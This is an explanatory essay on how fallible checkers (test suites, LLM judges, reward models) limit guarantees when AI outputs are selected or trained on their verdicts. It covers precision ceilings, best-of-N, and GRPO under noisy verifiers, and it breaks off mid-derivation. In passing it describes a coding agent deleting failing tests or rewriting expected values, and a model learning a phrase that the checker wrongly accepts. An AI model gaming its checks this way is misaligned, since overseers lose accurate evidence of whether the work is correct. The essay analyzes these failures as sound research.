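# Guarantees that depend on a checker, and what happens when the checker is wrong

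## Checkers, their errors, and guarantees that depend on them

People often report that a change to a program works by saying "the patch passes all tests." A patch is a set of edits to existing code, and a test is a small piece of code that runs the edited program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Taken literally, the report means only that somebody ran the tests and every result matched. Anyone who concludes from this that the fault is gone is also assuming that the expected results were right, that at least one test reaches the part of the program where the fault was, and that the author of the patch could not edit the tests.

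Many claims about AI systems depend on a checker, which is whatever is used to decide whether an output is acceptable. Developers use the checker's verdicts to choose among a model's outputs, train the model, or certify it as safe. The checker stands in for the intended property, which is what people want to be true of the output, and the claim holds only as far as the checker is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, observes that unit tests, majority votes, language models acting as judges and trained scoring models all accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

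### Two meanings of "oracle"

A checker is also called an "oracle", a term with two conflicting histories. The older one comes from the mathematical theory of computation. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing imagined a machine that follows a fixed table of rules except in one special state. In that state, it passes a question about whole numbers to an outside source, then continues along one of two paths depending on the answer. Turing called the source a kind of oracle and otherwise said only that it "cannot be a machine". Its answers are right by definition, and it never has to be built, so construction errors cannot arise. Theorems about such machines are conditional in a harmless way, because they describe what would be computable if the answers were available.

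In software testing, someone has to build the checker, which is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A few years later, in a passage that the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on the site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output. His examples included tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements. Bolton adds that oracles can be wrong, for example because a program that checks another program has its own bugs, a reference document is out of date, or an expert has forgotten something.

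Elaine Weyuker argued in 1980, as Cem Kaner recounts in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, that a full oracle is seldom attainable in practice and may not exist. If people write a program to find an answer, they have no known answer to compare with its output. Testers can then use partial oracles. For example, they can reject 7,000,000 as the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 without knowing the correct product. They can also ask a separate team to write a second version of the program and look for disagreements between the two, a method Barr and colleagues list as a "pseudo-oracle". Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, use both "oracle problem" and "non-testable system" to describe situations where applying an oracle is infeasible, and they note that conventional testing assumes an oracle is always available.

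Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles and related matters from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concern oracles that come from a formal specification, and 245 concern oracles derived from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 cover oracles that rely on failures that are obvious without any specification, such as crashes. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person must judge.

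*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers in AI training, states that "a verifier is not an oracle", using "oracle" in Turing's sense of something infallible. Software testers would call a verifier an oracle, because they use the word for a checker that can be wrong. Their usage fits AI systems better, and it makes "oracle" and "checker" synonyms.

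### The form of a relative guarantee

In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) use "specification" to mean the true, ideal requirement, which they warn may well differ from the written requirements or formal specification used in development. An oracle is *sound* for a program and a test, relative to that ideal, if the program behaved correctly on the test whenever the oracle passes it. The oracle is *complete* if it passes the program whenever the program behaved correctly on the test.

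Staats and colleagues observe that passing a test shows a program is correct on that test only if the oracle is sound, and that oracles in practice are rarely sound. An oracle usually checks only some of a program's outputs, so it misses faults in the others. Oracles can also be incomplete, meaning that they reject correct results, though this is less often by design. In their example, an oracle expects 1⅓ and rejects the program's answer of 1.3334, which is accurate enough for the application.

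The general argument behind a checked output has two premises:

1. The checker accepts this output.
2. If the checker accepts this output, the output has the intended property.

These premises imply that the output has the intended property. The inference is valid, and running the checker establishes premise 1. Only premise 2 is open to dispute, and running the same checker again does not support it. The guarantee is therefore relative, because it provides only as much confidence in the output as people already have in the checker.

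Premise 2 is weaker than it may look, because it concerns only the output being checked. A test suite with known gaps can still be right about a particular patch, which is often a fair defense of the suite. This defense is less convincing when the generator (the model whose outputs the checker examines) has learned to produce whatever the checker accepts, or when someone has picked one output out of many because the checker rated it highly. Both processes favor outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

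Even with a sound oracle, passing every test in a suite shows only that the program behaves correctly on those tests. Correctness on all inputs requires the additional claim that the program also behaves correctly on the untested ones.

### Four kinds of checker

A *test suite* is a collection of tests. For example, an online shop that offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more might test its software by placing imaginary orders for $20 and $80, then comparing each shipping fee with the expected one.

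A *formal specification* states mathematically what a program must do, for example that the output list contains the same names as the input list, in alphabetical order. Given a suitable proof, a proof-checking program can confirm that the code meets the specification on every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do. But the proof covers only the specification as written. If the specification omits the requirement that the two lists contain the same names, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

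An *LLM judge* is a language model used to grade another model's output. For example, a company that uses AI to summarize customer calls might ask a second model whether each summary leaves out a complaint. Comparing strings can't answer that kind of question, so training and evaluation in medicine, science and open-ended writing rely on LLM judges. However, a judge's mistakes can depend on how an answer looks as much as on its content.

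A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs. Typically, people see two replies to the same question, such as how to get red wine out of a carpet, and pick the better one. Trained on many such choices, the reward model can predict which reply people would prefer. Developers then use its score in place of human judgment when they train a chatbot or select among its replies.

Much current training replaces the reward model with an automatic check, an approach called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A program scores the model's output by comparing its final answer with an answer key or running its code against tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the term came from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the approach popular. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes a group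 of answers to one question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker accepts two. The average reward is 0.25, each accepted answer scores about +1.73, and each rejected one scores about −0.58. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, it still scores +1.73, the same as the correct one, because the scores depend only on what the checker accepted. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that this family of methods amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

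### Where the errors enter

The online shop shows different ways a checker can be wrong. Suppose the owner wants free shipping on orders that come to $50 *after* discounts, but the written requirement is only "orders of $50 or more". The requirement misstates the owner's intent, so every test that follows it faithfully has the same mistake. Now suppose the requirement is right, but the author of a test types "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The test then misstates the requirement, so a correct program fails on an order of exactly $50 and a program with the same mistake passes.

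Accurate tests can still miss errors if they cover too few cases. For example, a program that wrongly starts free shipping at $60 passes accurate tests at $20 and $80. If an AI coding agent writes the program and has permission to change the test files, it can also delete a failing test or replace the expected value with whatever its program returns. The program then passes all tests, but this is no evidence that it works correctly.

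Distinguishing these errors matters because a remedy for one does not fix the others. Adding tests improves coverage, but tests derived from a misstated requirement repeat the misstatement. Comparing the tests with the written requirement will uncover the slip about "more than 50" but not the missing discount, because someone has to ask the owner about that. Taking away the agent's permission to edit tests leaves all the other faults in place. The errors also have different effects. Thin coverage can only let wrong programs pass, whereas a misstated or misrendered requirement can also make correct programs fail.

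Gupta and Joshi similarly group checker errors in RLVR by the part of the training setup they come from. Reference answers may be wrong or incomplete. The software may extract or normalize the model's answer badly. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". The test suite or judge may be faulty, or the model may have access that lets it alter the checker or its surroundings. Gupta and Joshi also treat the choice of target as a separate decision. If the designers care about valid reasoning, the checker makes an error when it accepts a correct final answer that the model reached through flawed steps.

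Misstated intent probably never disappears entirely. Kaner's essay reports a 1998 argument by the testing specialist Doug Hoffman, with the example of a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4. The output matches the expectation, but something is plainly broken. A tester can add a time limit, but the test would still miss changes to memory, files on the disk, or an email the program was not supposed to send. Nobody can write down the complete state of a computer before and after a test, so every expectation omits something that could matter.

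A checker may also reject a correct program. Barr and colleagues describe DAISTS, an early system that runs a program to test it against an equation it should satisfy, such as the rule that adding an item to a stack that has room and then removing it gives back the original stack. If the two sides of the equation give different results, either the program or the equation may be wrong.

### Error rates and a running example

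A *false acceptance* occurs when the checker accepts an output that lacks the intended property, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects an output that has the property. Let *t* be the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The false-rejection rate is then 1 − *t*, and the false-acceptance rate is *f*. A complete checker has *t* = 1, and a sound one has *f* = 0.

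Papers more often call these errors false positives and false negatives, but what those terms mean depends on which verdict counts as positive. In work on RLVR, a "positive" is an answer that earns a reward, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepted. For a judge that screens text for harmful content, the positive verdict is usually "harmful", so a false positive is a harmless text that the judge flagged, which is a false rejection. A low false-positive rate therefore means few false acceptances in the first case and few false rejections in the second. Kaner's essay avoids this ambiguity by using "miss" for a false acceptance and "false alarm" for a false rejection.

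If a generator gets 200 of 1,000 outputs right, a checker with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05 would accept 190 of the correct outputs and 40 of the 800 wrong ones. The same checker might then examine 1,000 outputs on a harder task, where the generator gets only 20 right.

| | 200 of 1,000 correct | 20 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that the checker accepts | 190 | 19 |
| Wrong outputs that the checker accepts | 40 | 49 |
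| All accepted outputs | 230 | 68 |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 17% | 72% |

In both columns the checker gives the right verdict on 950 of the 1,000 outputs, but an accepted output is probably correct on the easier task and probably wrong on the harder one. Someone who knows only that the checker is "95% accurate" cannot tell whether an accepted output is probably correct.

*Precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are in fact correct, captures the difference. If *p* is the share of all outputs that are correct, then

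precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

which gives 83% for the easier task and 28% for the harder one. The relation is simpler in terms of odds, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows. By Bayes' rule, one acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *t*/*f*, provided the checker's errors do not depend on the generator once correctness is fixed. In the example *t*/*f* is 19. Odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 19 to 49. The factor is the checker's whole contribution, and the rest of the assurance has to come from the generator.

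The odds also show roughly how accurate a checker would need to be. Suppose 99% of accepted outputs should be correct, with *t* still at 0.95. The checker may then accept at most about one in 420 wrong outputs on the easier task, and about one in 5,100 on the harder task. The checker has to be more accurate when the generator succeeds less often, which is a problem because people most want to rely on a checker instead of their own judgment when tasks are hard.

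All of this assumes that *t* and *f* are known. Measuring them requires another oracle to determine which outputs are correct. An audit uses a slower and more expensive one, such as an engineer who reads each patch. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparison with a "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but they concede that nobody can know its answers outside trivial cases. They mention that human judgment could define correctness instead, which would make correctness subjective. Otherwise, a published error rate is relative to the auditor who measured it.

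Youden's index, *J* = *t* − *f*, is often used to summarize both rates in a single number. As Rad and colleagues explain, *J* is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that does worse than chance. The running example has *J* = 0.90. A checker that accepts everything has *t* = *f* = 1 and so *J* = 0, even though it accepts every correct output. If the generator's success rate is *p*, the checker accepts a share *f* + *Jp* of all outputs. When *J* = 0, the acceptance rate therefore doesn't depend on how good the generator is.

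*J* gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, but precision does not. In the running example, either raising *t* to 1 or lowering *f* to 0 brings *J* to 0.95. On the easier task, raising *t* to 1 increases precision only from 82.6% to 83.3%, while lowering *f* to 0 increases it to 100%.

A more serious limitation is that neither *J* nor the rates behind it show which outputs the checker gets wrong. Suppose one checker accepts a random 5% of wrong outputs, and another accepts every output that contains a certain stock phrase, which appears in 5% of wrong outputs. An audit would find *f* = 0.05 for both. But a model in training can learn to write the phrase, while it cannot learn to trigger random errors. Accepting the phrase is therefore an *exploitable error*, a false acceptance that a model can learn to trigger at will. As the model learns to do this, *f* on its outputs climbs from 0.05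 toward 1. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training experiments with deliberately planted error patterns. Some patterns delayed learning, some made it level off, and some made it collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted well which of these would happen.

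## Theory of choosing among many outputs with a fallible checker

A language model that writes with some randomness can produce a different output each time it attempts a task. Developers can therefore draw N outputs, run a checker on them, and submit one that the checker accepts. If the checker never made mistakes, one correct output among the N would be enough to solve the task. The share of tasks with at least one correct output is called *coverage*, and it can keep growing over a wide range of N.

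Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, as judged by the projects' own tests. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage for the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000.

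MATH has no tests to run, so Brown and colleagues tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a combination of the two. Over the same range of samples, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, who reused the released samples, puts the majority vote near 43%. The vote stalls because it submits the most common final answer, so a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples adds to coverage but never wins the vote. With enough samples, the vote succeeds only on problems where the model's most common answer is correct.

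### The ceiling

Iyengar derives an exact formula for checkers that accept or reject. Suppose a generator solves a task with probability *p*, and the checker accepts correct outputs with probability *t* and incorrect ones with probability *f*. An output is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The developer submits one accepted output at random, or nothing if none is accepted, which counts as a failure.

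Success requires that at least one of the N outputs passes, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^N, and that the submitted one is correct. A passing output is correct with probability *a*/*s*, however many others pass alongside it. So

success = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

In Iyengar's proof, the outputs arrive in random order, so choosing a passing output at random is equivalent to choosing the first one that passes. The formula therefore also applies to a developer who samples until an output passes, up to a limit of N samples.

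As N grows, success approaches *a*/*s* and never exceeds it. This ceiling is the checker's precision on that generator's outputs. With the checker from the running example (*t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05), the numbers are:

| Samples | Coverage, *p* = 0.2 | Success, *p* = 0.2 | Coverage, *p* = 0.02 | Success, *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 77% | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 87% | 28% |
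| 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 28% |

On the harder task, 100 samples contain a correct answer 87% of the time, yet the success rate levels off near 28%. Another 900 samples make a correct answer almost certain to exist but don't improve the success rate, because the ratio of wrong to right outputs among those that pass stays the same. To raise this limit, the developer needs a better generator or a checker with a higher *t*/*f*. Halving *f* to 0.025 would raise it to 44%. If *f* were zero, even a low *t* would only increase the number of samples needed.

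With a single sample, the success rate is *tp*, lower than the *p* the developer would get without a checker. Iyengar found a large drop of this kind with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues. Filtering a single attempt through an LLM judge cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agents had no second attempt.

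### Repeated failure as a warning

The formula describes one task, and it gives the wrong result if *p* is an average over tasks of different difficulty. If half of a workload has *p* = 0.2 and half has *p* = 0.02, the ceilings average to 55%, but using the average *p* of 0.11 gives 70%. Averaging causes the same error in coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would mean 96% coverage after ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured solve rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

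Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had earlier argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit the accuracy resampling can reach. They used the tests from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, as the checker, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ to judge which solutions were actually correct. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts are, the weak model can't catch up with any number of samples. Several models they tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

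They also found that the more attempts a model needed before a program passed, the more likely that program was wrong. Each attempt is a fresh draw, but a string of rejections is evidence that the task is hard, and programs that pass on hard tasks are more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simplified model to Llama 3.1 8B in which 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy tasks with probability 0.87 and hard ones with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17%, and after two it falls to 3%. A second attempt has a 26% chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 19% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. For a third attempt, the chances are 15% and 21%. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct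 one does good, the developer should stop after two rejections, even if sampling is free.

In the experiments, when harm was set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the ratio of harm to benefit was high enough, the best number was zero. At low ratios, the Code Llama models could benefit from many more attempts than the Llama 3.1 models, because their share of wrong programs rose more slowly with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

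The pattern also appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to get an accepted solution, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the solutions flagged far fewer as wrong, at most 25% even in the last group.

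*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with many tasks and a limited budget, trying each unsolved task once and then moving on to the next solves more tasks than persisting with each until it is solved. This also holds with a fallible checker, as long as the checker's two error rates sum to less than 1 (equivalently, *J* > 0).

### Weak and strong generators

Studies appear to disagree on whether stronger generators make checkers more or less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have more false positives. Iyengar presents his results as a replication of theirs but reports the opposite trend. On HumanEval+, the share of false positives rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with solve rate is 0.97 across 17 models.

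Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues divide the wrong outputs that pass by all outputs that pass, which gives 1 minus precision. Iyengar divides them by all wrong outputs, which gives *f*. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 88% (invented figures), and the tests accept every correct program. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 900 wrong ones, of which about 14 pass alongside 100 correct ones. The strong model writes 120 wrong ones, of which about 37 pass alongside 880 correct ones. The wrong share of accepted programs is 12% for the weak model and 4% for the strong one, even though the strong model's wrong programs are twenty times as likely to pass.

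Precision still determines how far to trust an accepted output, but the rise in *f* suggests that checkers contribute less to precision as generators improve. The rise also occurs with LLM judges. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a weak and a strong judge each accepted more than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers to natural-language reasoning problems.

For reward models, part of the effect comes from where developers set the passing score. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. When he reset the score so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, they did so under only 9 of the 19. A test suite has no passing score to adjust. With either kind of checker, values of *t* and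 *f* measured on one generator may not hold for a newer one.

### When more judges make things worse

If one judge is unreliable, it seems natural to ask several and take a majority vote. Let *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that a majority of *k* judge calls accepts. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two, so Iyengar's condition for *k* calls to lower it is

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁.

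Voting hurts if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances, but an increase in false acceptances alone is not enough.

Iyengar gives an example where voting makes the checker accept more wrong answers. Each call accepts 60% of the wrong answers with probability 0.75 because they are plausible, and accepts the rest with probability 0.05. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A large majority vote accepts nearly all of the plausible ones and none of the others, or 60% in total. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting leaves *T* at 0.9, and with *p* = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each call accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, voting raises *T* from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though false acceptances increase by the same amount.

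Repeated calls to real judges gave mixed results. On MATH-500, making nine calls instead of one, each to a judge chosen at random from eight LLMs, raised false acceptances by 5.2% and true acceptances by 2.6%. The condition for harm held on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. Success improved by 1.2 percentage points with 4 samples and by 4.8 with 64. But if a judge call uses as much of the budget as a new sample, always making nine calls was a poor use of that budget on both benchmarks.

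A stricter rule is to submit an output only if all *k* judges accept it. If their errors were independent, each acceptance would multiply the odds of correctness by *t*/*f* again, and confidence would grow very quickly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the case where some wrong outputs are harder to catch than others. The wrong outputs that survive the early judges are then mostly the hard ones, so each further judge adds less. In Han's simulated case, half of the outputs are correct, each judge catches 70% of the errors, and the verdicts of two judges on a wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. Ten such judges bring precision to 98.2%, whereas ten independent judges would bring it to 99.9994%, a failure rate about 3,000 times lower.

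If a share *w* of wrong outputs fools every available judge, unanimous approval can't raise precision above *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*), even if the judges never reject a correct output. On the harder task of the running example, a *w* of just 1% caps precision at 67%. If judges sometimes reject correct outputs, requiring approval from a long series of them can even drive precision toward zero. Han shows this with judges that, on average, accept correct outputs 2.2 times as often as wrong ones. It happens when, among the outputs that nearly every judge accepts, correct ones are rarer than wrong ones. Han's remedy is to add a different kind of check, such as another model family or an external tool, rather than more judges of the same kind.

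### Submitting the top-scoring output

Developers who use a reward model often submit the highest-scoring of N outputs, a method called *best-of-N*. As N grows, the reward model's average error rate matters less, because the selected output comes from closer to the top of the score range. Iyengar proves that the success rate converges to the precision at the very top, which is the share of outputs scored there that are correct.

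Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct. It gives a score of 9 to 150 correct and 10 wrong outputs, a score of 10 to one correct and three wrong outputs, and lower scores to the rest. Accepting every output that scores 9 or above gives 92% precision. Best-of-N succeeds 76% of the time with 10 samples and 86% with 20. With 100 samples, an output scoring 10 appears about a third of the time, and success drops to 71%. With 1,000 samples success is 26%, and with more it approaches 25%, the share of outputs scoring 10 that are correct.

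In practice, the better method varies by benchmark. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. The top-scoring answer was correct on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when judges' votes selected the answer. On GPQA, choosing the top-scoring answer reached only about 43%, less than a single judge call.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit using the *ROC curve*, which plots *t* against *f* for every possible passing score. The paper proves that best-of-N and sampling until an output clears a very high passing score converge to the same success rate. In the limit, the odds of success are the generator's original odds multiplied by the slope of the curve at the origin, where the passing score is strictest. In the example above, 1/200 of correct outputs and 3/800 of wrong ones score 10, so the slope is 4/3. Odds of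 1 to 4 become 1 to 3, which is the 25% limit. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

They also prove that extra samples never reduce best-of-N's success if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher-scoring answer is never less likely to be correct than a lower-scoring one. The invented reward model breaks this rule at a score of 10.

With two samples, best-of-N's success depends only on *p* and the area under the whole ROC curve, while with very many samples it depends on one corner of that curve. Good results at small N therefore guarantee nothing about large N. In one of Dorner and colleagues' experiments, several judges chose among answers to a grade-school math question and performed almost identically up to three samples, then diverged. On the full set of such questions, a judge with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion when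 there were few samples and fell behind when there were more. A pilot with four samples per question is thus a weak basis for deploying a scorer to choose among a thousand.

### What the formulas assume

The most important assumption is that, given the task, the N outputs are independent. Language models often repeat themselves, and Iyengar acknowledges that his formula does not model duplicate or near-duplicate answers, which may bias it, especially at large N. If all N outputs are copies and the checker treats them alike, the success rate stays at *tp* however large N is. On the easier task of the running example, that rate is 19%, far below the ceiling of 83%.

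The formula also needs values of *t* and *f* for each task. Stroebl and colleagues found that the original HumanEval tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 tasks, and that these tasks caused much of the trouble. Pooled rates can mislead even when they are accurate. On GPQA, Iyengar's method used pooled rates to predict a gain of 10.0 points from nine judge calls with 64 samples. This was about twice the real gain, because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty.

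Its record as a forecasting tool is uneven. Iyengar fitted it on small pilots and predicted success for up to 8,192 samples. With simulated checkers on MATH and programming problems, its predictions were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a fitted power law, which keeps predicting growth. With real tests on programming problems, the errors were 2.1 and 2.8 points, respectively. The power law did better for top-score selection on SWE-bench, because forecasting top-score selection is sensitive to the few outputs with extreme scores. The mathematics behind the ceiling is sound, but estimating the ceiling for a particular system is harder.

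All of these results assume a fixed generator. Selection discards outputs without changing *p*, *t* or *f*, but training the generator on the checker's verdicts can change all three.

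## Theory of training on a fallible checker's verdicts

Training makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely, so the checker soon examines a different mix of outputs. The result of training depends largely on whether the checker keeps making the same mistakes.

In the harder task of the running example, the checker accepts 19 correct outputs and 49 wrong ones. In a crude model of training, the generator learns to reproduce exactly the mix of outputs that the checker last accepted. After one round, 28% of its outputs are correct, which is also the ceiling for selection. If the checker accepts a fresh, random 5% of wrong outputs each time, every round multiplies the odds of correctness by 19, and the share of correct outputs rises to 88% after the second round and 99% after the third. But if the checker accepts wrong outputs because of a stock phrase, as in the earlier example, all of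 the generator's wrong outputs contain that phrase after one round, and further rounds bring no improvement.

Rad and colleagues developed a theory for checkers that make random mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) develops one for mistakes that depend on what the output looks like.

### Random errors

Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that *t* and *f* do not depend on anything else about an output. Rad and colleagues study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group-based training loop described earlier. Their result follows in four steps.

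1. For one question, let *p* be the probability that the model answers correctly. Training changes the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Reinforcing a correct answer raises the log odds in proportion to 1 − *p*, and reinforcing a wrong one lowers them in proportion to *p*.
2. Let *A* and *B* be the average scores of correct and wrong answers after the comparison with the group. Correct answers appear with probability *p* and wrong ones with probability 1 − *p*, so the average push on the log odds is *p*(1 − *p*)*A* − (1 − *p*)*pB* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *B*).
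3. Before the comparison, correct answers earn *t* on average and wrong ones earn *f*. Subtracting the group's average lowers both equally. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, then gives *A* − *B* = (*t* − *f*)/σ = *J*/σ.
4. A small change in the log odds changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. With a step size of η,

rate of change of *p* = η(*J*/σ)[*p*(1 − *p*)]².

Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If *J* is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. If *J* is zero, training pushes *p* in no consistent direction, so it drifts with random sampling. If *J* is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate. When *J* is above zero, lowering it slows learning but doesn't change the final result, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". Halving *J* roughly doubles the number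 of steps needed.

The speed also depends on σ, which varies with *t*, *f* and *p*. In the running example, *J* is 0.90 on both tasks. Learning starts at 86% of its speed with a perfect checker on the easier task, but at only 50% on the harder one, because most of the variation in reward there comes from false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi note that the scaling by *J* is exact only if training subtracts the group's average without dividing by σ.

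The squared term makes learning fastest when the model succeeds about half the time. It also makes learning impossible when the model never succeeds (*p* = 0), because training then has no correct answers to reinforce. Rad and colleagues extend the equation to a model with several correct and several wrong methods of answering. The sign of *J* still determines whether training favors correct or wrong methods. When *J* is above zero, the correct method that was most common at the start displaces the other correct ones, so the model becomes more accurate but less varied.

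To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of each problem's tests as correct and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs for each setting.

| *t* | *f* | *J* | Solved after training |
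|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 occurred as predicted. Training with a checker only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The claim about the final result remains open because each run lasted 1,410 steps, which was too short to show whether the models trained with noisy checkers would eventually catch up.

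At *J* = 0.3, training with the checker that made only false acceptances gave a worse result than training with the one that made only false rejections. Rad and colleagues relate this to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear, but their formulas for late training predict the opposite. The share of wrong answers falls as 1/time² if the checker makes no false rejections (*t* = 1) and as 1/time otherwise, so false rejections should do more harm. The prediction for early training fits the result better. At the model's initial success rate, σ is about 0.44 with the false acceptances and 0.19 with the false rejections, so the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast with the false rejections. However, a single gap of 1.4 percentage points is weak evidence for a general rule.

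Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one they started with. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiment but analyzed it in theory. With the penalty, the model settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. If *J* is above zero, it ends up better than the reference but short of perfect, and if *J* is below zero, it ends up worse but doesn't collapse entirely. *J* therefore affects the final accuracy as well as the speed, which Gupta and Joshi use to explain why some experiments with random errors found lasting losses.

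### Errors that depend on the output

According to Gupta and Joshi, the field's largest gap is the lack of a comparable theory for exploitable errors in group-based training. Moya and colleagues supply part of such a theory. They allow errors to depend on the output, but assume that the checker never rejects a correct output (*t* = 1) and that training follows the exact *gradient* of the acceptance rate, the change in the model's parameters that raises this rate fastest. They leave out sampling noise and the division by σ.

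Every output is then correct, an accepted error (which they call a hack) or rejected. Let *p* be the share of correct outputs and *h* the share of accepted errors. The checker accepts a share *s* = *p* + *h*, and a fraction *q* = *h*/*s* of what it accepts is wrong, so *q* is 1 minus precision.

Training of this kind never lowers *s*. But *p* = *s*(1 − *q*), so correctness falls whenever

*s* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *s*).

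The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more outputs. If *s* rises from 60% to 70% while *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward goes up but the share of correct outputs drops from 48% to 42%.

To see what moves *q*, let **c**, **e** and **r** be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Each is a vector that points toward the parameter changes that make its group more likely. Moya and colleagues show that

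rate of change of ln(*h*/*p*) = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(**e** − **c**)·(**c** − **r**) + *q*‖**e** − **c**‖²],

so *q* grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

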